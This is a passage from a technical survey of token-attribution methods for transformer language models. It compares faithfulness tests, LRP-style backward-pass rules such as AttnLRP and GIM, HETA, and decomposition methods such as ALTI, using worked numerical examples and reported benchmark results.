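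Integrated gradients (IG) scored 57 percent with RoBERTa on SNLI, a dataset that tests whether one sentence follows from another, but −14 percent with an older recurrent network on the same data. On the third task of bAbI, a set of artificial reading puzzles, IG scored −28 percent with RoBERTa, while the plain gradient scored 34 percent. Most methods had their clearest effect in the 10 to 20 percent of tokens they ranked highest, and their rankings of less important tokens were noisy.

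Masking can also reveal the correct label. If a method marks "bad" as evidence for negative reviews, the next round masks "bad" only in negative reviews. A visible "bad" then indicates a positive review, so the model's accuracy can rise. Madsen and colleagues argue that this leakage can make a method look less faithful than it is, but never more faithful.

The bigger limitation is that every result describes newly trained models instead of the one somebody wants to explain. The procedure also requires 45 training runs for each method on each dataset, because it uses nine masking levels and five random seeds. That was feasible for RoBERTa but isn't practical for a large language model, so the results are now mainly useful as evidence that no method is best in every setting.

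### Recovering planted evidence

A tester can also create a prompt in which the relevant tokens are known. Zhang, Wang and colleagues, in *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, hid the sentence "The password to get into the zone of Hagazin is 'Yin'" in a long unrelated essay and asked for the password. The invented name prevents the model from answering from memory. They first checked that the model answered correctly, then computed scores for the token "Yin" and measured

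$$\text{hit ratio} = \frac{\text{total score of the instructions, the planted sentence and the question}}{\text{total score of the prompt}}.$$

In a test of seven methods on Llama-2-7B, more than half of the total score went to the unrelated text, even in short prompts. The hit ratio dropped steeply in prompts longer than about 1,000 tokens, and above 2,000 several methods were close to a baseline that gives every token the same score. Much of the misplaced score went to punctuation and common words such as "the".

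Part of this decline occurs because longer prompts contain more unrelated tokens. Suppose 100 tokens are relevant and a method gives each of them 20 times the score of an unrelated token. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the hit ratio is 2,000 / 2,900, or 69 percent. In a prompt of 4,000 tokens, it is 2,000 / 5,900, or 34 percent, even though the method separates the tokens equally well. The baseline falls from 10 percent to 2.5 percent. A method that kept this contrast would stay far above the baseline, so the extra tokens don't explain why some methods ended up close to it.

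The recovery rate, or recall, avoids this effect by using only the ranking. It is the share of planted tokens that appear within a fixed budget of top-scored tokens. Liang and colleagues used the top 10 percent for hidden keys and up to 30 percent for longer chains of variable assignments. Random scores recover a share equal to the budget on average, so a recall of 35 percent is good with a 10 percent budget but hardly better than chance with a 30 percent budget.

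The test assumes that the unrelated text has no influence on the answer. Its meaning has none, but a model may still use a full stop or a paragraph break to locate sentences, and a score for that token would then be correct. Replacing the essay with another and seeing whether the log-probability of "Yin" changes can partly check for this influence. The bigger limitation is that copying a password takes little reasoning. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* goes further by training classifiers on data with artificial cues, so that the scores can be checked against a known behaviour. Madsen and colleagues consider this the most valid alternative to their own test, but warn that a model may behave differently on inputs without a planted cue.

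### Randomizing the weights

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) tests whether scores depend on the trained model at all. The first check replaces the weights with random numbers, often layer by layer from the output downwards, and recomputes the scores. The second trains a model on shuffled labels, so it can't learn the task. In both cases the scores should change substantially.

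Some image attribution methods failed randomization tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass, produced similar pictures with trained and random weights. According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), only two of the tested methods passed fully. When a network was trained on shuffled labels and could only guess, many methods still produced sensible outlines of a handwritten zero. The pictures were convincing because they showed the digit's edges, which are in the image whatever the network has learned.

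Later studies weakened the conclusions about individual methods. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome depends on the task, and that guided backpropagation passes on a task designed to control for this. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) points out that the original tests ignored the sign of the scores, which puts methods whose signs carry meaning at a disadvantage. For gradient×input in a language model, the absolute score grows with the length of the token's embedding. If randomization leaves the embedding table unchanged, tokens with long embeddings can rank high both before and after it, even if the signed scores are unrelated.

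The evidence for transformers is limited. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) applied the checks to integrated gradients (IG) on a BERT text classifier. IG passed because its scores looked arbitrary as soon as the first layer was randomized, but the similarity figures are averages over only ten examples. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) reports that removal methods pass reliably, but its tests cover small networks and image models. These results are encouraging for the methods tested, but they may not hold for a large generative model.

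The architecture alone can also keep some scores similar. The running sum carries the last token's embedding directly into the final hidden state whether the model is random or trained, so that token may score high either way. Someone running the check on a language model should therefore compare signed scores, leave out the last token, and also randomize the embedding table.

Sarpong and Commey call the checks necessary but not sufficient. Random scores, for example, pass every time because they change completely whenever anyone recomputes them. Passing is therefore very weak evidence in favour of a method, though failing is a good reason to investigate or drop it.

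### A minimum test protocol

Most people who can run the model themselves can also run the following tests. They need at least 100 prompts from the intended task, with the target and the answer held fixed.

1. Include a random baseline. For each prompt, shuffle the method's own scores among the tokens at least five times. Shuffling keeps the sizes of the scores and the expected number of kept words the same, so only their placement differs.
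2. Use two replacement schemes, such as a neutral token and words from an unrelated text of the same length. If the better of two methods changes with the replacement, the test hasn't separated them.
3. Report two metrics that can disagree. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency are a suitable pair, whereas RISE adds almost nothing to comprehensiveness. Add MAS if people will read the sizes of the scores as well as their order.
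4. Plant evidence where the task allows it. Use invented facts, several positions and at least two prompt lengths, and report recall next to the budget.
5. Repeat the runs with different prompts and random seeds, and calculate the difference between the method and its shuffled scores prompt by prompt. If these differences have a standard deviation of 0.2, the average over 100 prompts has a standard error of 0.02. That is more than twice the gap of 0.009 between random scores and gradient×input on IMDb.

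With 20 removal steps, each replacement scheme needs 20 forward passes for each of the two orders and a total of 100 for the five shuffles, so two schemes need 280 passes per prompt. At 0.31 seconds per pass, the figure given earlier for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on film reviews, 100 prompts take about 2.4 hours on one GPU, plus the time to compute the scores and run the planted prompts.

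## Changing the backward pass to get better scores

Many of the errors described so far arise at a few operations. Normalization makes component scores add up to zero, products count the same input twice, and a softmax or a closed gate can shrink a gradient to almost zero. Several research groups have therefore replaced the derivative at these operations and kept the rest of the backward pass the same. The forward pass doesn't change, so the scores still describe the original model's output.

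### Sharing out the output score

The idea comes from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015. LRP divides the output score among the neurons of the last layer, then divides each neuron's portion, called its relevance, among that neuron's inputs, and so on back to the tokens. The relevances in every layer should add up to the output score, a principle called conservation.

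For a neuron that computes $z_j = \sum_i x_i w_{ij}$, the basic rule gives each input a share in proportion to its contribution:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon}\,R_j .$$

The small number $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. If two inputs contribute 6 and −2 to a neuron with value 4, and the neuron's relevance is 8, the inputs get 12 and −4. If the neuron also adds a constant bias, the bias absorbs part of the relevance, so the inputs get less in total. An activation function has only one input, so that input gets all of the relevance. This is called the identity rule.

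Almost all the per-neuron divisions in these rules cancel. Let $g$ be a neuron's relevance divided by its value. Ignoring $\varepsilon$, the rule above becomes $g_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\,g_j$, which is how an ordinary gradient passes through a linear layer. For an activation function $y = \phi(u)$, the identity rule gives $g_u u = g_y y$, so $g_u = g_y\,\phi(u)/u$. The only change to the backward pass here is to use $\phi(u)/u$ instead of the slope $\phi'(u)$. Multiplying the resulting gradient by the input gives the LRP scores.

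For the activation function SiLU, $\phi(u)/u$ is $1/(1+e^{-u})$, which is always positive. This fixes the sign error in the earlier closed-gate example, $5 \cdot \text{SiLU}(2 - 6b)$ at $b = 1$. There, gradient×input gave the token "not" a score of +1.6, although the token lowered the output by 9.2. The identity rule gives the token −0.54 and the constant 2 +0.18, which add up to the output, −0.36. The token's score now has the right sign but is still far too small as an estimate of its effect, because LRP divides up the existing output, not the change from an output without the token.

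### Rules for normalization, products and softmax

Transformers need further rules because their normalization factors and attention weights depend on the input. The table compares the usual replacements with the ordinary derivative. In the table, $g$ is the gradient arriving from the output side.

| Operation | Ordinary backward pass | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Activation function, $y = \phi(u)$ | $\phi'(u)\,g$ | $g\,\phi(u)/u$ |
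| Normalization, $y = h/\sigma$ | $g/\sigma$ minus a correction for the change in $\sigma$ | $g/\sigma$ |
| Product, $y = ab$ | $bg$ to $a$, $ag$ to $b$ | $bg/2$ to $a$, $ag/2$ to $b$ |
| Softmax, from scores to weights $p$ | $p_j(g_j - \sum_k p_k g_k)$ | depends on the method |

Freezing the normalization factor $\sigma$ makes normalization behave like a linear layer, so component scores add up to the output instead of to zero. This happened in the earlier example, where the components (3, 0) and (0, 4) scored 0.6 and 0. But the second component's score of 0 doesn't reflect its effect on the length of the hidden state.

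Halving the gradient at products corrects the double counting. In the running example $f = 2a + ab$ at $a = 1$ and $b = 3$, the ordinary derivatives are $2 + b = 5$ and $a = 1$. Halving only the part that comes from the product gives

$$2 + \tfrac{3}{2} = 3.5 \quad\text{and}\quad \tfrac{1}{2} = 0.5 .$$

Multiplying by the inputs gives scores of 3.5 and 1.5, which add up to 5. Integrated gradients (IG) gives the same scores but needs many backward passes to approximate them. The two methods agree because both factors grow in proportion along IG's path from zero, so each derivative of the product averages half its final value. In the query-and-key example, halving reduces the score from 360 to the correct 180.

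Halving no longer matches IG when one factor contains a constant. For $f = (1 + a)b$ at the same inputs, the output is 6 and IG gives (1.5, 4.5). Halving gives (1.5, 3), and the remaining 1.5 is assigned to the constant.

Researchers disagree most about how to handle softmax. In 2022, Ali and colleagues proposed treating the attention weights as constants, so all relevance goes back through the value vectors and the queries and keys get none. AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues published in 2024, also sends relevance through the attention weights to the queries and keys. *Playing the network backward* (2026) draws the same distinction among rules for image transformers.

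AttnLRP's softmax rule turns out to be the ordinary derivative in another form. As You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, write it, an attention score $s_j$ gets the relevance

$$R_{s_j} = s_j\Big(R_{p_j} - p_j \sum_k R_{p_k}\Big).$$

If $c_k$ is the gradient with respect to attention weight $p_k$, that weight's relevance is $R_{p_k} = p_k c_k$. Substituting this into AttnLRP's softmax rule gives the score $s_j$ times its gradient, $p_j(c_j - \sum_k p_k c_k)$, which nearly vanishes under attention self-repair. AttnLRP therefore corrects the products around softmax but does not fix the self-repair problem.

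The rule also breaks conservation. In the earlier example with scores (2, 2, −2) and values (1, 1, 0), the attention weights have a total relevance of 0.991 before halving, but the scores get only 0.036. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026), which uses AttnLRP on logit differences to study language models' mistakes, accepts looser conservation in exchange for more faithful importance scores.

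### Implementing the rules in one backward pass

Because only a few derivatives change, ordinary software can do the rest. LXT's documentation lists three places to edit, namely the activation functions, attention and normalization. In PyTorch, most of the edits take one line each:

```python
y = h / rms.detach()                         # normalization: constant scale
y = u * torch.sigmoid(u).detach()            # SiLU: use SiLU(u)/u as the slope
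y = 0.5 * (a * b) + 0.5 * (a * b).detach()   # product: halve both gradients
```

The `detach()` call returns the same numbers but makes PyTorch treat them as constants, so each line gives the usual output with a different gradient. In attention, the value gradients must be divided by 2 and the query and key gradients by 4, because gradients pass through two products to reach the queries and keys. AttnLRP can apply these divisions outside the attention calculation and still use fused attention, because it uses the ordinary softmax derivative.

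This version of LRP therefore needs the same number of passes as gradient×input. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) uses it to score the inputs of forecasting models, and likewise describes it as one backward pass with small local changes.

Older LRP software replaces whole modules and needs new code for each architecture. *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025) avoids this with DynamicLRP, which defines rules for 47 basic tensor operations, such as addition and matrix multiplication. It applies these rules along the graph of operations that PyTorch already records for its backward pass.

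PyTorch stores only the values needed to compute ordinary gradients. For $c = a + b$, both derivatives are 1, so PyTorch stores neither $a$ nor $b$. But Lee and Millan Arias's rule for addition shares relevance in proportion to $|a|$ and $|b|$, so it needs both. When a value is missing, DynamicLRP creates a placeholder, called a promise, and continues back through the graph until it finds a stored tensor. It recalculates the missing value from that tensor, then passes on the relevance it had held back.

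This rule for addition isn't equivalent to gradient×input. If $a = 3$, $b = -1$ and the relevance of $c$ is 2, the basic LRP rule gives 3 and −1, while DynamicLRP gives 1.5 and 0.5. Both pairs add up to 2, but DynamicLRP gives $b$ a positive score even though $b$ lowered the sum.

DynamicLRP had rules for 31,440 of the 31,465 operations in 15 models, including language, image and speech transformers and the non-transformer language model Mamba. This coverage shows that the program can run on these models, but it doesn't show that the scores are faithful. The clearest evidence of faithfulness comes from an image transformer, where the gap between the lowest-first and highest-first deletion curves was 1.46 for both DynamicLRP and AttnLRP, compared with about 0 for gradient×input and random scores. In tests on two text models, both with fewer than a billion parameters, the top-scored token was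 inside the model's predicted answer at least 97 percent of the time, but these tests didn't include gradient×input.

In the same image test, gradient×input ran at 59.9 iterations per second, DynamicLRP at 9.7 and the AttnLRP program at 6.0. The one-line edits above should be much closer in speed to ordinary backpropagation, because they use PyTorch's own gradient code.

### GIM's softmax temperature

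GIM, Edin and colleagues' method, freezes normalization and halves products as AttnLRP does, but keeps the ordinary slope of the activation function. Its third change is meant to counter self-repair. In the backward pass only, GIM divides the attention scores by a temperature of 2 before recomputing softmax. It then puts the flatter weights $p'$ into the usual gradient formula:

$$p'_j\Big(c_j - \sum_k p'_k c_k\Big).$$

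In the example with scores (2, 2, −2) and values (1, 1, 0), dividing the scores by 2 gives (1, 1, −1). The weights change from (0.495, 0.495, 0.009) to (0.468, 0.468, 0.063). The gradient for the first score rises from 0.0045 to 0.468 × 0.063, or about 0.030.

The exact derivative of softmax at temperature 2 has another factor of 1/2, which would make the result 0.015. PyHealth, a software library for medical prediction models with its own version of GIM, omits this factor. According to comments in its code, Edin's reference code omits it too, so GIM uses 0.030. Including the factor would change the ranking of tokens as well as the size of the scores, because it would halve the gradients through queries and keys but not those through values.

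Even 0.030 is only 3 percent of the 0.991 drop in output when both agreeing positions are removed. The change also isn't specific to self-repair. In the earlier example where one position dominates, with scores (6, 0, 0) and values (1, 0, 0), it raises the gradient 17-fold, from 0.0049 to 0.082, compared with about 7-fold in the self-repair example. If every position contributes exactly the same amount, the gradient is zero at any temperature.

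A standard fused attention function can't use a different temperature in its backward pass than in its forward pass, but calling it twice can produce the same result. One call uses the normal temperature with the queries and keys detached, and gives the output and the value gradients. The other uses temperature 2 with the values detached, and gives the query and key gradients. Doubling these query and key gradients removes the factor of 1/2 that the higher temperature introduces.

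Two details of the published software affect how to read its scores. The example on the GIM package's PyPI page, *gim explain*, differentiates the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative log-probability of the target token. Multiplying this gradient by the input therefore gives scores with the opposite sign from those for the log-probability. PyHealth sums the coordinates of a token's modified gradient without multiplying them by the embedding. For the earlier embedding (3, 4) with gradient (4, −3), it would return 1, whereas gradient×input gives 0.

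### How much GIM improves the scores

Edin and colleagues compared GIM with five other methods on seven instruction-tuned models, from 1 to 9 billion parameters, and six datasets. The tasks were answering questions, checking facts, and classifying sentiment and hate speech. These are some of the results on the fact-checking dataset FEVER, where higher comprehensiveness and lower sufficiency are better:

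| Method | Llama 8B, comprehensiveness | Llama 8B, sufficiency | Qwen 1.5B, comprehensiveness | Qwen 1.5B, sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient×input | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.59 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.03 | 0.67 |
| TransformerLRP | 0.21 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.63 |
| AttnLRP | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.23 |
| GIM | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.31 |

Edin and colleagues use the name TransformerLRP for the 2022 approach that holds attention weights constant. GIM and AttnLRP both did much better than gradient×input with the same number of passes. The difference between GIM and AttnLRP was smaller and less consistent. Among the five models with AttnLRP results on FEVER, GIM had higher comprehensiveness than AttnLRP on two, the same on two and lower on Qwen 1.5B. On Twitter sentiment, GIM did better on four of the five, by 0.01 to 0.06.

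Edin and colleagues also added the changes to gradient×input in different combinations. On FEVER, comprehensiveness changed as follows:

| Changes to gradient×input | Llama 1B | Qwen 1.5B | Average of five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.37 |
| Frozen normalization and halved products | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Those two and softmax temperature | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.60 |

Nearly all the improvement on this dataset therefore came from freezing and halving. Edin and colleagues report that the temperature change helped most models across all six datasets, particularly Gemma 2B and the Llama models.

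Freezing and halving worked much better together than separately, and the scaling rule introduced earlier may explain why. With freezing alone, products still double the total, and with halving alone, normalization still reduces it to zero. With both changes, both operations pass back the right total, although softmax, biases and the ordinary slope of the activation function can still change it.

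The evidence for the temperature change is weaker. Edin and colleagues chose it by experiment, looking for changes that approximated the effect of removing several attention scores together and gave faithful explanations, so some of its advantage may reflect a good fit to the tests. They acknowledge that they can't show the gain comes from countering self-repair, because temperature also affects the backward pass in other ways. They couldn't explain the poor result on Qwen 1.5B, whose gradients were about a hundred times larger than the other models'.

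### Disagreement with leave-one-out

You et al. raise the main objection to these methods, which is that LRP scores often approximate leave-one-out poorly. They attribute this to LRP's rules for products and for softmax.

They object to the product rule because its scores can depend on the order of multiplication. Take $x_1 x_2 x_3$ with inputs 2, 3 and 4, which gives 24. If the model computes $(x_1 x_2)x_3$, the rule gives 12 to $x_3$ and 12 to the product $x_1 x_2$, which then splits into 6 and 6. If it computes $x_1(x_2 x_3)$, $x_1$ gets 12 and the others get 6 each. In both versions, setting any one input to zero lowers the output by 24, and IG from a zero baseline gives each input 8.

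They tested this on handwritten digits with two small attention networks that had no softmax. The networks had identical weights and computed the same function, but multiplied the query, key and value matrices in a different order. AttnLRP's scores for the two networks had a correlation of only 0.79 with each other, and correlations of 0.07 and −0.07 with leave-one-out. IG gave identical scores for both networks, but these had a correlation of −0.37 with leave-one-out.

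This proves that the rule doesn't give a unique answer for longer products. The ambiguity matters less when explaining one standard transformer, because the softmax between the two multiplications in attention fixes their order. Comparing scores across implementations of attention without softmax would be riskier.

To test the softmax rule, You and colleagues fine-tuned a 12-layer BERT model to classify film reviews. They compared AttnLRP with CP-LRP, their name for the 2022 approach that treats attention weights as constants. The deletion gap in the table is the lowest-first deletion curve minus the highest-first curve, so larger is better.

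| Method | SST, correlation with leave-one-out | SST, deletion gap | IMDb, correlation with leave-one-out | IMDb, deletion gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |

On SST's single sentences, ignoring the softmax path more than doubled the correlation with leave-one-out. Applied to one layer at a time, the change helped most around layers 6 and 10. On the longer IMDb reviews, ignoring the softmax path made almost no difference.

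In the deletion tests, however, AttnLRP did slightly better than CP-LRP on SST, and both did better than leave-one-out itself on both datasets. This is possible because leave-one-out can give low scores to repeated evidence. Low agreement with leave-one-out is therefore a problem when predicting the effect of deleting one word, but it doesn't show that the scores are poor for other purposes.

Edin and colleagues' results partly answer this. With Llama 8B, holding the attention weights constant gave a comprehensiveness of 0.21 on FEVER, far below AttnLRP's 0.65. There was also a gap on Twitter sentiment (0.34 against 0.68), so the type of task doesn't fully explain the difference from BERT. The MLP blocks may explain part of it, because Llama's multiply two signals and BERT's don't. Edin and colleagues describe TransformerLRP as freezing only normalization and attention weights, which would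 leave the MLP product double-counted. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* notes that early implementations of the 2022 method used LRP rules only in the attention blocks.

CP-LRP and GIM respond to the same weakness in the softmax gradient, but CP-LRP removes the path through the attention scores while GIM strengthens it. Removing the path gives the queries and keys no credit, so it is a poor choice for explaining why a head attended to a particular position. You et al. tested only BERT and small networks, and didn't propose a new rule.

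A practical response is to test different rules on the model in question. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) does this for transformers trained on gene activity in cells, choosing the most faithful combination of LRP rules separately for each architecture. The chosen combination will look better than it is on the examples used to choose it, so a fair test needs new examples.

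### HETA and second derivatives

Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, add information that a single gradient doesn't contain. Their score for token $i$ is

$$\text{score}_i = M_i\,(\beta S_i + \gamma I_i).$$

Here $M_i$ measures how strongly attention carries information from the token to the prediction, accounting for the size of the token's value vectors. $S_i$ estimates the curvature of the target's log-probability from second derivatives with respect to the token's embedding. $I_i$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's predictions before and after masking the token. Pramanik and colleagues set both weights, $\beta$ and $\gamma$, to 0.5. None of the three terms can be negative, so the score doesn't show whether a token raised or lowered the target's probability.

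The curvature term is meant to find influence that the gradient misses, but it misses some of the same cases. One of the paper's examples is $\log(1 + e^u)$, which is nearly flat when $u$ is very negative. At $u = -10$, the first and second derivatives are both about 0.000045. The term also uses only second derivatives within one token's embedding. For $2a + ab$, the second derivatives with respect to $a$ alone and $b$ alone are zero, so the curvature term is zero for both tokens even though they interact. The masking term can detect influence in both examples, but it isn't a gradient method.

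HETA's reported gains are large on some measures. On LongRA, a test of long-range word associations, it scored 10.3 on Soft-NC with the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J, while the best of nine other methods scored 2.05. Its lead was much smaller on standard deletion tests with the same model and dataset, where it scored 0.60, compared with 0.59 for the next-best method and 0.52 for IG. The comparisons did not include AttnLRP or GIM, the most relevant alternatives. HETA's masking term also gives it an advantage in any test that removes tokens.

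Some of the other figures are inconsistent. Pramanik and colleagues built 2,000 paragraphs, each from a relevant and an irrelevant passage. They normalized the scores to sum to 1, then subtracted the irrelevant passage's share from the relevant evidence's share. With non-negative scores, the result can't exceed 1, but they report 4.80 for HETA on GPT-J.

The reported running times have similar problems. Full HETA reportedly took 455 seconds for 1,000 examples of 512 tokens on one A100 GPU, or 0.46 seconds each. But masking every token separately requires 512 forward passes per example, each of about 6 trillion operations. At the GPU's peak of about 312 trillion operations per second, that would take 10 seconds per example, or 5 if the program reuses results for the positions before each masked token. Computing the second derivatives would add to that. The reported time for examples of 1,024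 tokens is also 455 seconds.

Pramanik and colleagues acknowledge that HETA takes more time and memory than gradient methods. At 1,024 tokens, the full version used 53.2 GB on GPT-J. A version that approximates the second derivatives and splits the text into overlapping windows used 31.7 GB and took 46 percent less time, while the deletion score fell from 0.61 to 0.58. However, the windows can miss connections between distant parts of a prompt, which matters most when the evidence is far from the question.

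## Tracing importance through hidden states and reasoning steps

Changing the backward rules improves the scores, but each input token still gets a single number, which doesn't show how its influence reached the output. Write $h^l$ for all the hidden states after layer $l$, with $h^0$ for the embeddings. The chain rule multiplies the derivatives of every layer:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial h^0} = \frac{\partial f}{\partial h^L}\,\frac{\partial h^L}{\partial h^{L-1}}\cdots\frac{\partial h^1}{\partial h^0}.$$

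Each layer adds its output to the existing hidden state, so each factor in the chain-rule product has the form $I + A_l$. The identity matrix $I$ comes from the residual path, which carries the hidden state forward unchanged, and $A_l$ is the derivative of what the layer adds. For two layers, the product is $I + A_1 + A_2 + A_2A_1$, with one term for each route: past both layers, through only the first, through only the second, or through both. The number of terms doubles with each layer, so a 32-layer model has more than four billion. A token's score sums the contributions from all these routes, so different contributions can produce the same score. In the two-layer case, a score of 2 could come from contributions of 3, −2, 0.5 and 0.5, or entirely from the last route.

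The backward pass already computes a gradient at every hidden state, so scoring the hidden states takes almost no extra computation. Interpreting those scores is harder, because by the middle layers the vector at the position of "dog" also contains information from the rest of the sentence. A high score there therefore doesn't mean that the word "dog" mattered.

### How much of a token its hidden state still holds

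Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, measured this mixing in a 12-layer BERT model, using 408 short texts with an average of 58 tokens. They differentiated each hidden state $h_j^l$, instead of the model's output, with respect to every input embedding $x_i$. They then took the norm of each derivative and divided it by the total over all input tokens:

$$c_{i,j}^l = \frac{\lVert \partial h_j^l / \partial x_i \rVert}{\sum_k \lVert \partial h_j^l / \partial x_k \rVert}.$$

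This is input token $i$'s share of the hidden state at position $j$. The median share of the position's own token was 30.6 percent after the first layer, 14.4 percent after the sixth and 10.7 percent after the last, still far above the 1.7 percent that each token would get from an equal split among 58. The position's own token always had the largest share in the first three layers, but another token had a larger share at 18 percent of positions by the sixth layer and at 30 percent in the last two. Most of the added context came from neighbouring words, although the share from distant words grew in later layers.

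A word can make up a small share of a hidden state and still be recoverable from it. Brunner and colleagues also trained a linear map to turn hidden states back into input embeddings, then looked for the closest embedding in the same text. In the last layer, this found the right token 93 percent of the time. The two results are compatible because a small component of a vector can identify a word if no other word contributes in that direction. Neither result shows which part of the hidden state later layers use.

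Attention weights don't reliably show the routes either. Brunner and colleagues prove that when a text has more tokens than a head's value vectors have dimensions, different sets of attention weights can produce exactly the same output. BERT's value vectors have 64 dimensions, so with 128 tokens they must be linearly dependent. This leaves at least 63 independent directions in which the weights can generally shift a little without changing their sum or the head's output.

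### Attributing the final hidden state

*Jacobian Scopes*, the 2026 paper that introduced two of the targets described earlier, starts from the final hidden state $y$ instead of a logit. If $J_t$ is the matrix of derivatives of $y$ with respect to token $t$'s embedding, Liu and colleagues choose a direction $v$ and define the token's influence as

$$\lVert v^\top J_t \rVert .$$

This is the saliency score for the target $v \cdot y$, with $v$ held constant. If $v$ is one word's row of the output matrix $W$, the target is that word's logit.

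To cover the whole predicted distribution $p$, they use the Fisher information matrix

$$F = W^\top\big(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top\big)W .$$

A small change $\delta$ in $y$ moves the distribution by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of about $\tfrac12\,\delta^\top F\,\delta$, so the distribution is most sensitive to changes along the leading eigenvector of $F$. When only two words have non-negligible probability, $F$ reduces to $p_1p_2(w_1-w_2)(w_1-w_2)^\top$, where $w_1$ and $w_2$ are their rows of $W$. Its leading eigenvector then points along $w_1 - w_2$, so the method ranks tokens exactly as saliency for the logit difference would. The two methods can differ when three or more words have non-negligible probability.

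The third choice of $v$ is the direction of $y$, which attributes the length of $y$. Liu and colleagues use it to study how a Llama model continues a series of numbers. High scores went to earlier stretches that resembled the most recent one when the series came from a chaotic system, and mostly to recent numbers when it came from a random walk. A weakness is that $y$ has already passed through the final normalization. If the learned scaling factors in that step were all equal, $y$ would always have the same length and every score would be zero. The target therefore depends on differences between those factors, and it misses any change in confidence that comes from a change in the direction of $y$.

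The length target sometimes improved only slightly on gradient×input in removal tests. On LAMBADA, which tests predicting a passage's last word, it scored 1.17 with Llama-3.2 3B, compared with 1.12 for gradient×input. With Qwen2.5 3B, the scores were 1.55 and 1.39. Liu and colleagues also note that their method doesn't account for the model's internal architecture. It changes what the scores explain, but it still gives one number per input token and no information about the layers between input and output.

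### Splitting each layer's output into contributions

Other methods follow the forward pass and need no gradients. At each layer, they split the new hidden state into the parts that came from each token and score each part by how close it is to the full state.

The split is exact for attention because a head's output is a sum. If head $h$ gives position $j$ the weight $\alpha_{ij}^h$, then position $j$ contributes

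$$z_{j\to i} = \sum_h \alpha_{ij}^h\, x_j W_V^h W_O^h$$

to the hidden state at position $i$. Here $x_j$ is the vector entering the attention block at position $j$, $W_V^h$ computes the value vector and $W_O^h$ projects it back to the width of the hidden state. The residual path contributes $x_i$. To get through normalization, the methods hold its scaling factor at the value from the forward pass, as the LRP rules do.

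ALTI, the method that Ferrando and colleagues proposed in 2022, scores a contribution $z$ to an output $y$ by

$$\text{closeness}(z, y) = \max\big(0,\; \lVert y \rVert_1 - \lVert y - z \rVert_1\big),$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ is the sum of absolute values. Suppose two tokens contribute (3, 1) and (1, 1), so that $y = (4, 2)$ with an L1 norm of 6. Without the first contribution, the norm is 2, so its closeness is 4. Without the second it is 4, so the closeness is 2. Dividing by the total gives shares of 67 and 33 percent.

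ALTI puts these shares into a matrix $C^l$ for each layer, with one row per position, and multiplies the matrices:

$$R = C^L C^{L-1} \cdots C^1 .$$

This accounts for the mixing that Brunner and colleagues measured. For example, a position in the second layer might take 70 percent from its own hidden state and 30 percent from a neighbour's. If token A makes up 80 percent of the position's own state and 40 percent of the neighbour's, it makes up 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 40 = 68 percent of the new one.

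ALTI covers only the attention block, including its residual path and normalization. Information Flow Routes (IFR), which Ferrando and Voita published in 2024, extends the approach to a graph of the whole model. According to *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a layer's output is the sum of the residual path, every attention head and the MLP block, and IFR scores each by the same closeness formula.

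In removal tests on text classifiers, ALTI beat every method that Ferrando and colleagues compared it with. On single sentences from film reviews, its comprehensiveness with BERT was 0.317, compared with 0.223 for integrated gradients (IG) and 0.074 for attention rollout, an older method that multiplies raw attention weights. Averaged over the four datasets tested with BERT, ALTI's comprehensiveness was 58 percent higher than IG's. However, the gradient×input scores in this comparison were unsigned, so words that counted against the predicted class could rank as highly as words that supported it.

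Most of the improvement over earlier decomposition methods came from using closeness. When Ferrando and colleagues scored each contribution by its length instead, comprehensiveness on the same sentences was 0.134. With closeness, the choice of norm mattered much less: comprehensiveness was 0.300 with L2 and 0.317 with L1. They chose L1 because a few dimensions of a transformer's hidden states have very large values, which dominate the L2 norm when it squares them.

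### Why closeness is not causal effect

A token's contribution can be far from the summed vector and still change it a lot. Suppose three tokens contribute (5, 0), (−3, 0) and (0, 1), so that $y = (2, 1)$, with an ℓ1 norm of 3. Removing the first contribution leaves (−3, 1), whose norm is 4, so the first token's closeness is max(0, 3 − 4) = 0. The second token's closeness is also 0, so the third receives all the importance. But removing the first contribution would change the first coordinate from 2 to −3, while removing the third would change the second coordinate only from 1 to 0.

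Closeness also treats every direction in the hidden state as equally important. In the earlier example with contributions (3, 1) and (1, 1), if the output depended only on the second coordinate, the two tokens would matter equally, but their shares would still be 67 and 33 percent. Multiplying the matrices adds a similar assumption, that later layers use a mixed hidden state in proportion to its contents. If a name makes up 20 percent of a position's hidden state and a later head copies only the name, ALTI still gives the name 20 percent of the credit.

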